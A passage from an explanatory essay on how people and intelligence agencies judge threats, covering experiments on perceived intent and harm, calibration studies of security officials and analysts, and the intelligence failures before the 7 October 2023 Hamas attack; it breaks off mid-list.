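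A higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake. An employee whose boss cheated him may well be worse off than one whose boss was unlucky, even if the pay cut is the same, because he now has to work for someone he can't trust. The next experiments used a question with a correct answer. Participants read about a town with a water shortage, saw a list of the costs go by quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. In the version that Scientific American describes, with 55 participants, the true total was $2,862. People who did not think anyone had caused the shortage deliberately estimated $2,753 on average, while people who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120, which is 79 percent too high.

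The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the error persisted when the experimenters paid participants to add up the water damage accurately. The experimenters couldn't pay for accuracy about the chief executive because that question had no right answer. The error also persisted when participants could enter punitive damages separately, so they probably weren't just including a fine in their damage totals.

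The two accounts differ on what the comparison group read. In Scientific American's account, the man diverted the river by accident, while in the Association for Psychological Science's, a drought caused the shortage. If it was a drought, the experiment varied both intent and whether anyone was to blame, so some of the extra $2,367 might come from having anyone to blame at all. The chief executive experiment doesn't have this problem, because he is responsible in both versions of the story.

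Ames and Fiske think people who want to blame someone exaggerate the damage to build a case against him. Their first paper inferred the wish to blame from participants' answers to other questions. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (Ames and Fiske, 2015) measured it with methods borrowed from animal research, where researchers infer motivation from what animals choose and how hard they will work for it. Participants who had read about an intentional harm were more likely to choose blaming, condemning and punishing over other appealing tasks. A second experiment measured how much effort participants put into blaming, how fast they did it and how long they kept going. This is decent evidence that intent makes people want to blame, but weaker evidence that wanting to blame inflates their estimates of the harm. Testing that would require changing the motive while keeping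 the intent fixed.

Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with different materials in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*. They gave stories of accidental and deliberate harm to 45 criminal judges (who had worked in criminal law for 19 years on average), 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without law degrees. All three groups rated deliberate harms as more severe, although the injuries were equivalent. This effect was larger among the lawyers, who rated deliberate harms about as severely as the public did but gave accidental harms lower ratings for severity and punishment. Baez and colleagues describe the lawyers as less biased because of those lower ratings, even though they widened the gap between deliberate and accidental harm. However, participants rated how harmful the *action* was, and some may have taken this as a question about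 wickedness.

In *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, participants rated the harm of acts of cultural appropriation. The average rating was 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control condition and 2.32 when the person had good intentions, so good intentions may also reduce perceived harm. Both experiments are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with new materials instead of repeating the original procedure, so they support the general claim more than they support the 39 or 79 percent.

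Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers may spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, and too little on malnutrition or global warming, partly because deliberate harms look bigger. The experiments support only part of this. Adding up the damage incorrectly is an error, but planners have good reasons to treat deliberate harm differently. Someone who diverted a river on purpose may do it again, and may choose a better spot next time. Knowing that a harm was deliberate therefore helps a defender anticipate future attacks, even though it doesn't help her measure the damage from the last one.

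### Power and suspicion

The story stated the chief executive's intentions, but people usually have to guess whether a foreign government is hostile at all. Their guesses seem to depend partly on how strong they feel. Some recent survey experiments suggest that people feel less safe when they feel stronger, whereas theorists of international relations usually assume that a stronger country has less to fear and will feel safer.

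In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months from its first nuclear bomb. All read that there was a 10 percent chance that the neighbour would eventually use nuclear weapons against them. Some read that their country was much more powerful and had a 90 percent chance of stopping the programme by attacking it. The others read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of working. Participants leading the more powerful country rated the neighbour as more threatening than the others did, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Power made the most difference among people who already believed that other countries often harbour aggressive intentions towards China.

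In a longer version in May 2024, 1,434 Americans played the leader of a country that was stronger than its neighbour, equal to it or weaker. Leaders of the strong country agreed more than leaders of the weak one that the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions (by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale). They were also more confident in their assessment of the threat, and were more willing to attack (by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale).

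The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely on gut feelings. Subordinates have to study their boss, who can get by with stereotypes of them. In another experiment, about a future crisis over Taiwan, Americans who answered under time pressure saw China as more threatening and aggressive, which fits the idea that people are more suspicious when they judge quickly and intuitively.

The effect on suspicion is small, and the effect on willingness to attack isn't evidence of a bias, because an attack with a 90 percent chance of success is a better option than one with a 5 percent chance. The evidence for the explanation has the same problem. One measure of "intuitive" thinking was whether participants agreed that it was better to take risky military action now than to face losses later, and a careful strategist might agree with that if her attack would probably work. Participants might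 also have first decided to attack and then judged the neighbour more sinister, which would be a different bias.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also links a sense of power to seeing more threat, but it can't establish the cause. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's power had grown saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. The link held after allowing for membership of the ruling party, but a broader nationalist outlook could still produce both beliefs. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, words for Soviet, Chinese and Viet Cong hostility appear closer to words for US strength than to words for US weakness.

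Earlier experiments on military strength gave mixed results. In one by Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, people whose country was stronger saw less military threat, so power does not always make people more fearful. Still, the newer results give reason to doubt that a government will become less suspicious as it becomes safer.

### Groups

Governments rarely leave these judgements to one person, and a group might correct its members' errors. Three large experiments reported in 2022 tested whether groups correct "hawkish" biases, which are errors that push people towards confrontation. The three biases were the tendencies to assume that the other side meant to do harm, to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it, and to take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

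Groups were as susceptible as individuals. Whether a group had a leader or decided as equals made no significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Discussion can cancel out errors if one member guesses too high and another too low, but not if everyone leans the same way.

Adding more people to a group isn't enough, but the experiments don't rule out better procedures, such as having members write down their estimates before they talk.

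### How many steps ahead people think

The errors described so far are all cases of too much suspicion, but people also often underestimate an opponent when they predict what he will do.

Economists use a guessing game to study how people anticipate opponents. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50, so she guesses 33. If she thinks the others will reason the same way and guess 33, she should guess 22. Each further step of this reasoning cuts the guess by a third, to 15, then 10, and after ten steps it is below 1. The guesses approach 0, and everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium.

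Real players stop long before that. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, the average first guess was about 37, with clusters of guesses near 33 and 22, and nobody guessed 0. In 2005 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran it as a competition with a cash prize and got more than 19,000 entries. The winning number was 21.6, which implies an average of 32.4. Camerer, Ho and Chong fitted a model of limited reasoning to many different games and found that people take about one and a half steps of reasoning on average.

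Stopping after a few steps of reasoning can be the right choice. In Nagel's game the average guess was about 37 and the target was two-thirds of that, about 25, so a guess of 22 would have beaten a guess of 0. Guessing 0 would have been correct if all the other players were perfectly rational, but they weren't. The best number of steps is one more than the other players take, so judging how far they will reason matters as much as reasoning well.

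But someone who stops at 33 assumes that the other players haven't planned their own choices. A security guard makes much the same assumption if he sees that thieves usually come through the front gate and moves all his patrols there, without asking how the thieves will respond. Brown and Cox's attacker got one step ahead of the experts by looking at their ranking and skipping the two attacks they thought most likely.

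People get better at the game with practice. When players see the average after each round, their guesses fall from round to round. A security service that faces a serious attack once in ten years gets much less practice, and the next attacker may be a different group with different habits.

### Defending against an attacker who learns

Unlike the guessing game, the simple security game in *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) includes an attacker. The study recruited 927 Americans online to play 100 rounds as defenders against a computer. In each round, the defender either watched or did nothing, and the opponent either attacked or did nothing. A defender who watched when no attack came lost 2 points. When an attack did come, a defender who was watching gained 3 points on average, and one who wasn't lost 10.

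Each participant defended against one of three attackers. The random attacker tossed a coin each round to decide whether to attack. The adaptive attacker kept a record of the defender's past choices, used it to predict her next one, and picked the best response. The third attacked in 2 rounds out of 15 on average, which is the game-theoretic strategy. Against this attacker, all defences have the same expected score. Participants began with 200 points, and a defender who watched at random in two-thirds of the rounds could expect to finish with 66.7 points whichever attacker she faced. The last column of the table, calculated from Moisan and Gonzalez's figures, shows how much of the possible improvement on that score participants achieved.

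| Attacker | Average final score | Best expected score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 | 49 percent |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 | 20 percent |
| Game-theoretic | 67 | 66.7 | None available |

People could gain the most against the adaptive attacker, because anyone who understood how it made predictions could lead it into mistakes, but few managed this. Against the random attacker, the best defence was to watch every time. People gradually learned to do so, and watched in 82 percent of rounds overall. Against the adaptive attacker, they watched in 67 percent of rounds and kept switching between watching and not watching, but the share of rounds in which they watched showed no sign of learning.

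Uncertainty also hurt participants more against the adaptive attacker. In one version, they knew what score each combination of choices would give. In another, the result of catching an attack depended on a probability they weren't told. This uncertainty lowered the average score from 163 to 107 against the adaptive attacker, but made no significant difference against the random one. Moisan and Gonzalez suggest giving network defenders a single estimated value for each outcome, which seems sensible if someone can estimate those values.

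The comparison is a bit unfair to the participants, since "always watch" is a much easier strategy to discover than the precise sequence of switches needed to fool a learning opponent. The experiment also doesn't compare people who believe they face an enemy with people who believe they face bad luck, because the experimenters told everyone that the opponent wanted to steal as many points as possible, even when it was only tossing a coin. This is useful for understanding threat judgement, because it means the people who did badly against the adaptive attacker already knew it was hostile but had trouble working out what it would do.

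### Taking the opponent's point of view

Trying to see the situation as the opponent does is an obvious remedy for both kinds of error. A government that realised its missiles looked threatening to its neighbour might be less puzzled by the neighbour's build-up and better at predicting what would come next. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, points out that most research on this advice has studied the effects of trying to take another's view, and very little has tested whether people get that view right.

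Her own experiment, with 839 Americans, used climate change and illegal immigration because people worry about each for different reasons. Half of the participants rated how much nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, contributed to their own concern about one of these issues. The other half guessed how people who *were* worried about it would answer. A guess counted as accurate if its combination of ratings fell within the plausible range for worried people. Landau-Wells then compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

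On average the guessers beat chance, but only because of those who thought the issue was dangerous themselves. Guessers who didn't share the worry were no more accurate than chance. They do seem to have been trying, because their wrong answers were off by less than random ones, but they had the wrong idea of the worried people. Sharing the belief that the issue was dangerous multiplied the odds of an accurate guess by two or three, and shared party or ideology didn't explain this. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help significantly.

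The successful guessers may have reported their own reasons for worrying instead of taking anyone else's perspective, and been right because they were similar to the people they were describing. That would be mirror imaging (assuming that an opponent reasons and values things as one does oneself). Mirror imaging tends to fail when the other side fears different things, which is when a government most needs to take the other side's perspective.

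This was an easy version of the task, since nobody was hiding anything and the people being judged were fellow citizens discussing familiar issues. Even so, the results show that people can make an effort and still fall well short of the truth. Landau-Wells compared their guesses only with random answers, not with those of a group told not to try, so her results can't show how much effort improves a person's guesses.

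Two experiments that she reviews did vary the effort and measured what people chose to do next. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek found that taking the other side's perspective could make American and Chinese participants either more or less inclined to escalate, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. Casler and Groves found that it made only Americans with particular partisan leanings more cooperative. This makes sense if people fill in the opponent's point of view from their existing beliefs. Someone who already thinks the other government is bent on conquest will imagine it planning for conquest and become more alarmed. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also questions perspective taking as a remedy for misperception.

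### Exaggerating an enemy and underestimating his plans

The same person can both overrate and underrate an enemy, because how much damage he does, how hostile he is and what he will do next are separate questions. Suppose a warehouse holds £50,000 of goods, and a thief who tries either the gate or the loading bay has a 50 percent chance of getting everything. The manager overestimates the loss by about as much as the water-shortage participants did, and puts it at £90,000. The last thief used the gate, so she spends her whole security budget there, which cuts a thief's chance of success at the gate to 10 percent.

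She now expects an attempted theft to cost her £9,000 on average. But a thief who sees the new gate will try the loading bay, where he still has an even chance of succeeding, so the average loss is actually £25,000. Her estimate is nearly two-thirds too low, even though she has overestimated the damage by 80 percent. Telling her to take thieves more seriously would probably make her overestimate the damage even more without correcting her estimate of the average loss, since she might just buy a stronger gate.

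This combination is an inference from separate experiments. None measured both errors in the same people, so we don't know how often they occur together, or whether people who are quick to see malice are worse at predicting an opponent's moves.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to professionals. Moisan and Gonzalez's defenders spent about five minutes on the task and earned 88 cents on average. Their carelessness at those stakes is weak evidence of how someone guarding a power station would behave. The stories in the other experiments supply facts that an intelligence officer would have to find out herself, such as a 10 percent chance of attack, and leave out most of what she would know about the particular government. These experiments can show that a detail shifts people's judgements, but usually not whether the judgements were too high or too low to begin with, because questions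 like "how threatening is this country, from 0 to 10?" have no correct answer.

Experience might remove these errors, and it is encouraging that players improved over repeated rounds of the guessing game. But the experienced judges still rated deliberate harms as worse, and a judge sees far more cases than an intelligence officer sees wars. An officer who has studied one hostile government for twenty years knows things about it that no online participant could. She may also have spent that time arguing that it is dangerous, and experiments on members of the public can't show whether her knowledge or her history of arguing that case influences her estimates more.

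## How accurate security officials' probability judgements are

Most questions in the experiments on intent have no correct answer, so they can't be used to measure how accurate professionals are. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman assembled the largest public set of officials' answers to questions that do have one, with 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials. The officials were studying at four military colleges, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO, that teach officers on their way to senior rank. About a quarter were civilians, from organisations such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. In most classes more than 90 percent of students took part, so the results don't just describe people who enjoy answering such questions.

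Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each one was true. Most were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they judged 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they judged 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they answered 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

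A 90 percent claim that is true 57 percent of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354, which is much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent. The survey's average score was 0.280, and 68 percent of officials scored worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of officials would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain.

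Statements the officials considered likely were true much more often than statements they considered unlikely, so their answers would have helped someone who only wanted to know which of two claims to believe. But the officials lost more points through overconfidence than they gained by distinguishing true statements from false ones.

Friedman compares the officials with two other groups. One was the more than 2,000 people who predicted world events over several years in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project. The other was 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one class at the National War College. The table shows how often claims were true when each group gave them an 80 or 95 percent chance.

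| Group | Given 80 percent | Given 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 55 percent true | 62 percent true |
| Good Judgment Project | 75 percent true | 85 percent true |
| Mechanical Turk | 55 percent true | 55 percent true |

The tournament forecasters were much better calibrated, and *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) also reports that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. But they answered different questions, and the organisers designed the tournament to improve their forecasts. The comparison with Mechanical Turk is fairer, and it suggests that a career in national security did little to improve the officials' calibration, at least when they answered quickly and without research.

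### A tendency to say yes

The officials' 90 percent claims were 33 points too high, while their 10 percent claims were 22 points too low. This suggests that they were especially likely to believe false statements, but Friedman might also have written too many false statements that sounded plausible. To test this, he wrote questions in opposite pairs and randomly chose which version each official saw. For example, some officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram.

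The average answers to the two versions of each question should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less because ties are possible. Across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent, and the total was above 100 percent for 244 of them. Officials may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or people may tend to agree with the statements they are asked about.

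Friedman suggests that this bias could contribute to exaggerated threats. That could happen if a government asks its analysts whether a group is planning an attack. But if it asks whether the group has given up violence, the same bias would make them too ready to say yes, and they might miss the attack. A "false positive" in this experiment means believing any false statement, whether it is alarming or reassuring. The effect is also fairly small, since an excess of 10 points across two answers is an average of 5 points per answer. An agency could easily check for the bias by giving opposite versions of a question to different analysts and adding up their answers.

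### What training changes

At the start of the survey, Friedman showed a random group of 689 officials how overconfident earlier classes had been and explained that almost everyone would have scored better with less certain answers. The officials spent about two minutes on this material. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't see it. That is a worthwhile gain for two minutes, although the trained group still did worse than 0.25. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

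Friedman attributes 91 percent of the improvement to the trained officials being less certain. Advice to be less certain is good for overconfident people, but it might not teach them to recognise *when* to be certain. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, found evidence of this problem among 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial course. Before and after the course, the analysts judged whether statements about the populations of large cities, such as "New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020", were true, and said how sure they were. They also gave ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population.

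Kelly and Mandel found that the analysts were overconfident about the ranges. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, about 56 percent of their ranges contained the right figure. On the true-or-false questions they were underconfident: their average confidence was 12 points below their accuracy. The course made them less confident on both exercises, which improved their ranges but worsened their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions.

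### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Analysts at work have more time than officials filling in a survey, and someone checks what they write. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the government's strategic intelligence unit. In the internal versions of their reports, they rated the probability of each forecast from 0 to 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later judged whether the forecast events had happened.

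These forecasts were far better than the survey answers. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent for 94 percent of them, and their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always quoted the base rate. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that would happen from those that would not. Calibration was good, and the remaining error was mostly underconfidence, by about 8 percentage points on average.

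Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were too ambiguous. Analysts had also given no number for 16 percent of their unconditional forecasts because the wording was too vague. Adding each group back with middling values raised the average score to 0.090 in one case and 0.097 in the other, so these omissions don't explain the good results.

Because the analysts were underconfident, Mandel and Barnes could improve the forecasts' calibration afterwards by making them more extreme. They changed 7.5 out of 10 to 9, 9 out of 10 to 10, and 1 out of 10 to 0. This cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but treating a 10 percent chance of war as zero would still be dangerous.

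The government's readers may have received less accurate forecasts than these scores suggest, because the finished reports left out the numerical probabilities. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and found that accuracy falls substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of words such as "likely".

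### Two American records

American reports have a more mixed record. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several US intelligence agencies wrote together. The reports expressed probabilities in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the number each forecast implied. Of the 24 forecasts that seemed to imply about 70 percent, 8 came true. Of the 22 that seemed to imply about 50 percent, only 2 did. As these analysts understood them, the reports greatly overestimated how likely events were.

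An internal prediction market, in which intelligence staff traded points on the same questions, was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the reports. Both overestimated how likely the events were, and only 18 of the 99 happened. Someone who knew that rate in advance and said 18 percent every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the market or the reports.

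Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, argues that Stastny and Lehner's study mostly measured how well its five readers could forecast. The readers had to give their own forecast for each question before reading the report, and may have had trouble setting that forecast aside. Their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the forecasts they inferred from the reports. The readers who forecast best also inferred the most accurate forecasts from the reports, though five people are too few to be strong evidence. Stastny and Lehner had checked for this kind of influence and considered it small.

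Mandel's objection seems right about the people who wrote the reports, since we can't judge their accuracy from these estimates. But a minister also has to guess what the words mean. For 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, estimates of the implied probability differed by at least 50 percentage points. A report isn't much use as a forecast if one experienced analyst takes it to mean 20 percent and another 70, whatever its author had in mind.

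Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied American intelligence estimates of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of about 200 testable judgements from 1957 to 1966 were correct, but accuracy improved greatly over that period. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, only 6 of 14 judgements expressed as certain were correct in 1957 and 1958, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

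Most of the early mistakes were false positives. In the 1950s, analysts wrongly judged at least twice that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany each intended to get nuclear weapons. Miller thinks the analysts learned from these failures. He checked several other explanations, including new satellites, staff turnover and vaguer language, and none fitted well. For instance, the satellites mostly photographed other countries, and the share of judgements too vague to test was slightly lower in the 1960s. Learning is a plausible explanation, but the case for it rests partly on ruling out the others.

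### Why the results differ

The advice on correcting for these biases is contradictory. Friedman recommends treating "likely" as closer to 60 percent than 90. The Canadian results suggest that the unit should say nearly 100 percent when it says 90.

Friedman's survey included 2,546 forecasts, and officials were even more overconfident on these than on questions about facts, though he warns that the forecasting questions may have been harder. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the Canadian results differed because those analysts made forecasts while Friedman asked mostly about facts. Using words instead of numbers made little difference to the officials' overconfidence. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

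Review by colleagues is a more plausible explanation. A manager checked each Canadian forecast, and the analysts usually consulted other experts before finishing a report. Friedman's officials answered alone, and he says his results measure their intuition. He suggests that organisations may restrain their members' overconfidence so much that they become underconfident. But several agencies also worked on the American reports, and a board of senior officials supervised the very inaccurate nuclear estimates of 1957 and 1958. Review may help, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration.

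Mandel and Barnes put more weight on accountability. Their analysts had to defend forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers, whereas nobody's career depended on a survey answer. The analysts were also more underconfident about questions that mattered more to policymakers, which supports this explanation. Kelly and Mandel therefore expected analysts to be overconfident in a test where little was at stake. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident on true-or-false questions, so people can be underconfident even when they don't have to defend their answers to anyone.

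Those questions were also fairly easy, and the analysts got 80 percent of them right before the course. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. This effect could explain much of the disagreement if the Canadian analysts had easier questions than Friedman's officials. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew well and had some choice over what to predict, whereas the officials had to answer questions on everything from troop numbers to oil exports.

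Mandel and Barnes have two replies to the suggestion that easy topics explain the results. In their original data, the analysts were more underconfident about the harder forecasts, which is the reverse of the usual effect. Mandel and Barnes also tested the suggestion directly in a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which extracted 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and converted the wording of 2,013 of them into probabilities. If easy topics were responsible, forecasts made with near certainty should have been especially good at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, but they were worse at this than the less certain ones. The reports' main conclusions were also as accurate as the other forecasts.

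These tests count against the simplest version of the explanation. But "harder" only meant harder than the unit's other forecasts, and the analysts did very well even on the harder ones, so all of the forecasts may have been easy compared with the survey questions. The other 1,609 forecasts in the follow-up were too vague to convert into probabilities. An analyst who is unsure can write that something "could" happen, an option that officials taking the survey didn't have.

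Analysts can also score well on discrimination by expecting things to stay the same. Besides the forecast that war was unlikely, Mandel and Barnes quote one that gave a 9 in 10 chance that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Both forecasts predict little change, though one does so with a low probability and the other with a high one. An analyst who always made predictions of this kind would look very good at separating true statements from false ones in quiet years, but would miss every surprise attack. The overall scores don't show how much of the Canadian analysts' success came from such forecasts.

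Friedman's officials and the Canadian analysts had different jobs, questions, amounts of time and reasons to be careful. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to analysts using conventional methods and to a prediction market, then changing one feature at a time. Until an agency runs such a trial, it is safest to correct each source's forecasts using that source's own record.

### Judgements about adversaries

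All these studies score judgements about world affairs in general, including defence budgets, elections and refugee numbers, so they don't show whether officials judge deliberate opponents less accurately than they judge other matters. Friedman found similar overconfidence in almost any subset of questions he examined, but a proper comparison would need equally difficult questions about opponents and about other subjects.

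Miller's online appendix has the one breakdown that bears on this. He classed China and the Warsaw Pact states as American adversaries throughout the period, and Egypt and Indonesia in some years. By his country figures, 25 of 27 judgements about China and the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies were correct, compared with a little under 80 percent for the other countries. After he allowed for the period, the type of government and other differences, the advantage in overall accuracy was no longer statistically significant. False negatives were still about 25 percentage points less common for adversaries. (A version that compares each country only with itself suggests that adversaries were judged less accurately, but it puts the drop at an impossible 172 percentage points.)

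American analysts in those years evidently judged enemies no less accurately than friends, and their most embarrassing errors concerned allies such as Canada and Belgium. But the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe never built nuclear weapons, so the analysts had little to miss there. China was the only one of these adversaries building a bomb, and the analysts were right in 13 of 15 judgements about it. That is a good record, but it concerns one country's nuclear ambitions, and predicting when and where an enemy will attack is a very different task.

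## Inquiries into attacks that defenders failed to expect

On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border barrier into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israeli intelligence already had a copy of the plan, Israeli soldiers had watched Hamas rehearse, and a non-commissioned officer had warned in writing that the rehearsals matched the plan. Scored forecasts include too few such attacks to show how well professionals judge an enemy who is about to strike, so most of the evidence comes from inquiries held after attacks.

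### What Israel knew

Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* describes a document of about 40 pages setting out the plan, which Israeli officers called "Jericho Wall". Hamas carried out much of it. According to The Conversation, this included an opening rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns on the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot.

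Accounts differ on when Israel got the plan, mainly because they count different documents. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* says Israeli intelligence found a fairly conceptual version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. An inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gives the same two years, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025). Preliminary findings in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس* date the first intelligence about such a plan to 2016 or 2017. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) says Israel had it "almost a year" before the attack, although Bergman and Goldman, whom it cites, say more than a year. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports the army's own finding that military intelligence did not know of the plan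 in May 2021. This finding is hard to reconcile with the other accounts unless the army meant the detailed version. Israel probably had the outline for about five years before the attack and the details for seventeen months.

It is less clear who knew about the plan. Ynet reports that it came to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention in 2018, whereas Jones and Pinfold had seen no evidence that anyone told political leaders about it. Herzi Halevi, the army's chief of staff, says he first heard of it in late October 2023. The head of the army's Operations Division was never briefed on it, according to Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. Some senior officers who studied the plan in the year before the attack didn't know that its core dated from 2018. If they had known that Hamas had been working on it for five years, they might have asked for more troops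 on the border.

Throughout the summer of 2023, the young women conscripts who monitored the border cameras saw Hamas members practising attacks on border posts and mock-ups of Israeli tanks. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports about unusual training near the barrier. In July, an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, noticed that Hamas exercises matched the Jericho Wall plan. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an email that a sergeant in the unit, known as V, sent to senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. She told them that Hamas had forces trained to carry out the plan, and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me."

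From the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack, Hamas fighters gradually activated 45 SIM cards. Shin Bet officers discounted this warning sign because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. At 1 a.m. on 7 October they reported that Hamas was making emergency preparations but judged that it didn't want to escalate. At 3:03 a.m. they warned other agencies of possible "offensive activity", and after a 4:30 briefing a team went south, which was far too little to stop the attack.

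### How the evidence fitted the belief

Most Israeli commanders believed that Hamas wanted calm so that it could govern Gaza and develop its economy, and that it couldn't mount a large invasion. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that planners expected a ground attack from at most eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes. The most extreme scenario prepared by Southern Command, which guards the Gaza border, involved only several dozen attackers.

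The officers found a harmless explanation for each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | How most officers read it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| The Jericho Wall document | An aspiration, or a guide to building up forces | A plan that Hamas would use |
| Training against mock border posts and tanks | A way to keep up skills and morale | Rehearsal |
| The 11-day war of May 2021 | A severe blow that left Hamas wanting calm | Encouragement, because Israel launched no major ground operation |
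| The 45 SIM cards | A repeat of the previous autumn | Preparation for an attack within hours |

Most of these readings were reasonable on their own, since armies write plans they never use and all armies train. But the officers explained away each item by appealing to a belief they should have used the items to test. Jervis described this habit in both Churchill and Chamberlain, and in this case the belief was wrong. The army's investigators found that nobody had discussed "what if we're wrong?"

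How much the SIM card activations should have alarmed an officer depended on how likely he already thought an invasion was. Suppose he puts the chance on any given night at one in 1,000, and expects to see activations like these before any invasion but also on one in 100 ordinary nights. Seeing them should raise his estimate to about 9 percent, which would still be ample reason to wake the soldiers on the border. A colleague who takes Jericho Wall seriously and starts at one in 100 should go up to about 50 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. These numbers are invented, but they show that the previous year's quiet autumn weakened the sign without making it worthless.

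Commanders were also focused on other threats. The General Staff considered Hamas's roughly 15,000 rockets the main threat from Gaza, and senior officials ranked Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank above Gaza. A Southern Command planning document from November 2022 devoted one of its roughly 60 pages to a large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid" rather than an "invasion".

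The army did eventually ask some officers to challenge its assumptions. These "red teams" re-examined whether Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. They delivered their conclusions at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed with the prevailing view.

### What the inquiries concluded

The army released its main findings in February 2025. Its investigators said the army had grossly underestimated Hamas and wrongly believed that Hamas did not want war. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that they judged the surprise more severe than that of the 1973 war.

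In March the Shin Bet admitted that it had not treated the plan as a realistic threat. It added that it had few spies in Gaza after a botched operation there in 2018, that Israel had overestimated its barrier, and that a government policy of buying calm had allowed Hamas to arm. Netanyahu's office responded that the Shin Bet's chief should have woken the prime minister that night.

A committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations and reported in November 2025. It considered a few of them unsatisfactory. Ynet reports that investigators often lacked expertise and that key inquiries concentrated too narrowly on particular hours of the attack. Israel National News lists the six causes of the disaster that the committee identified:

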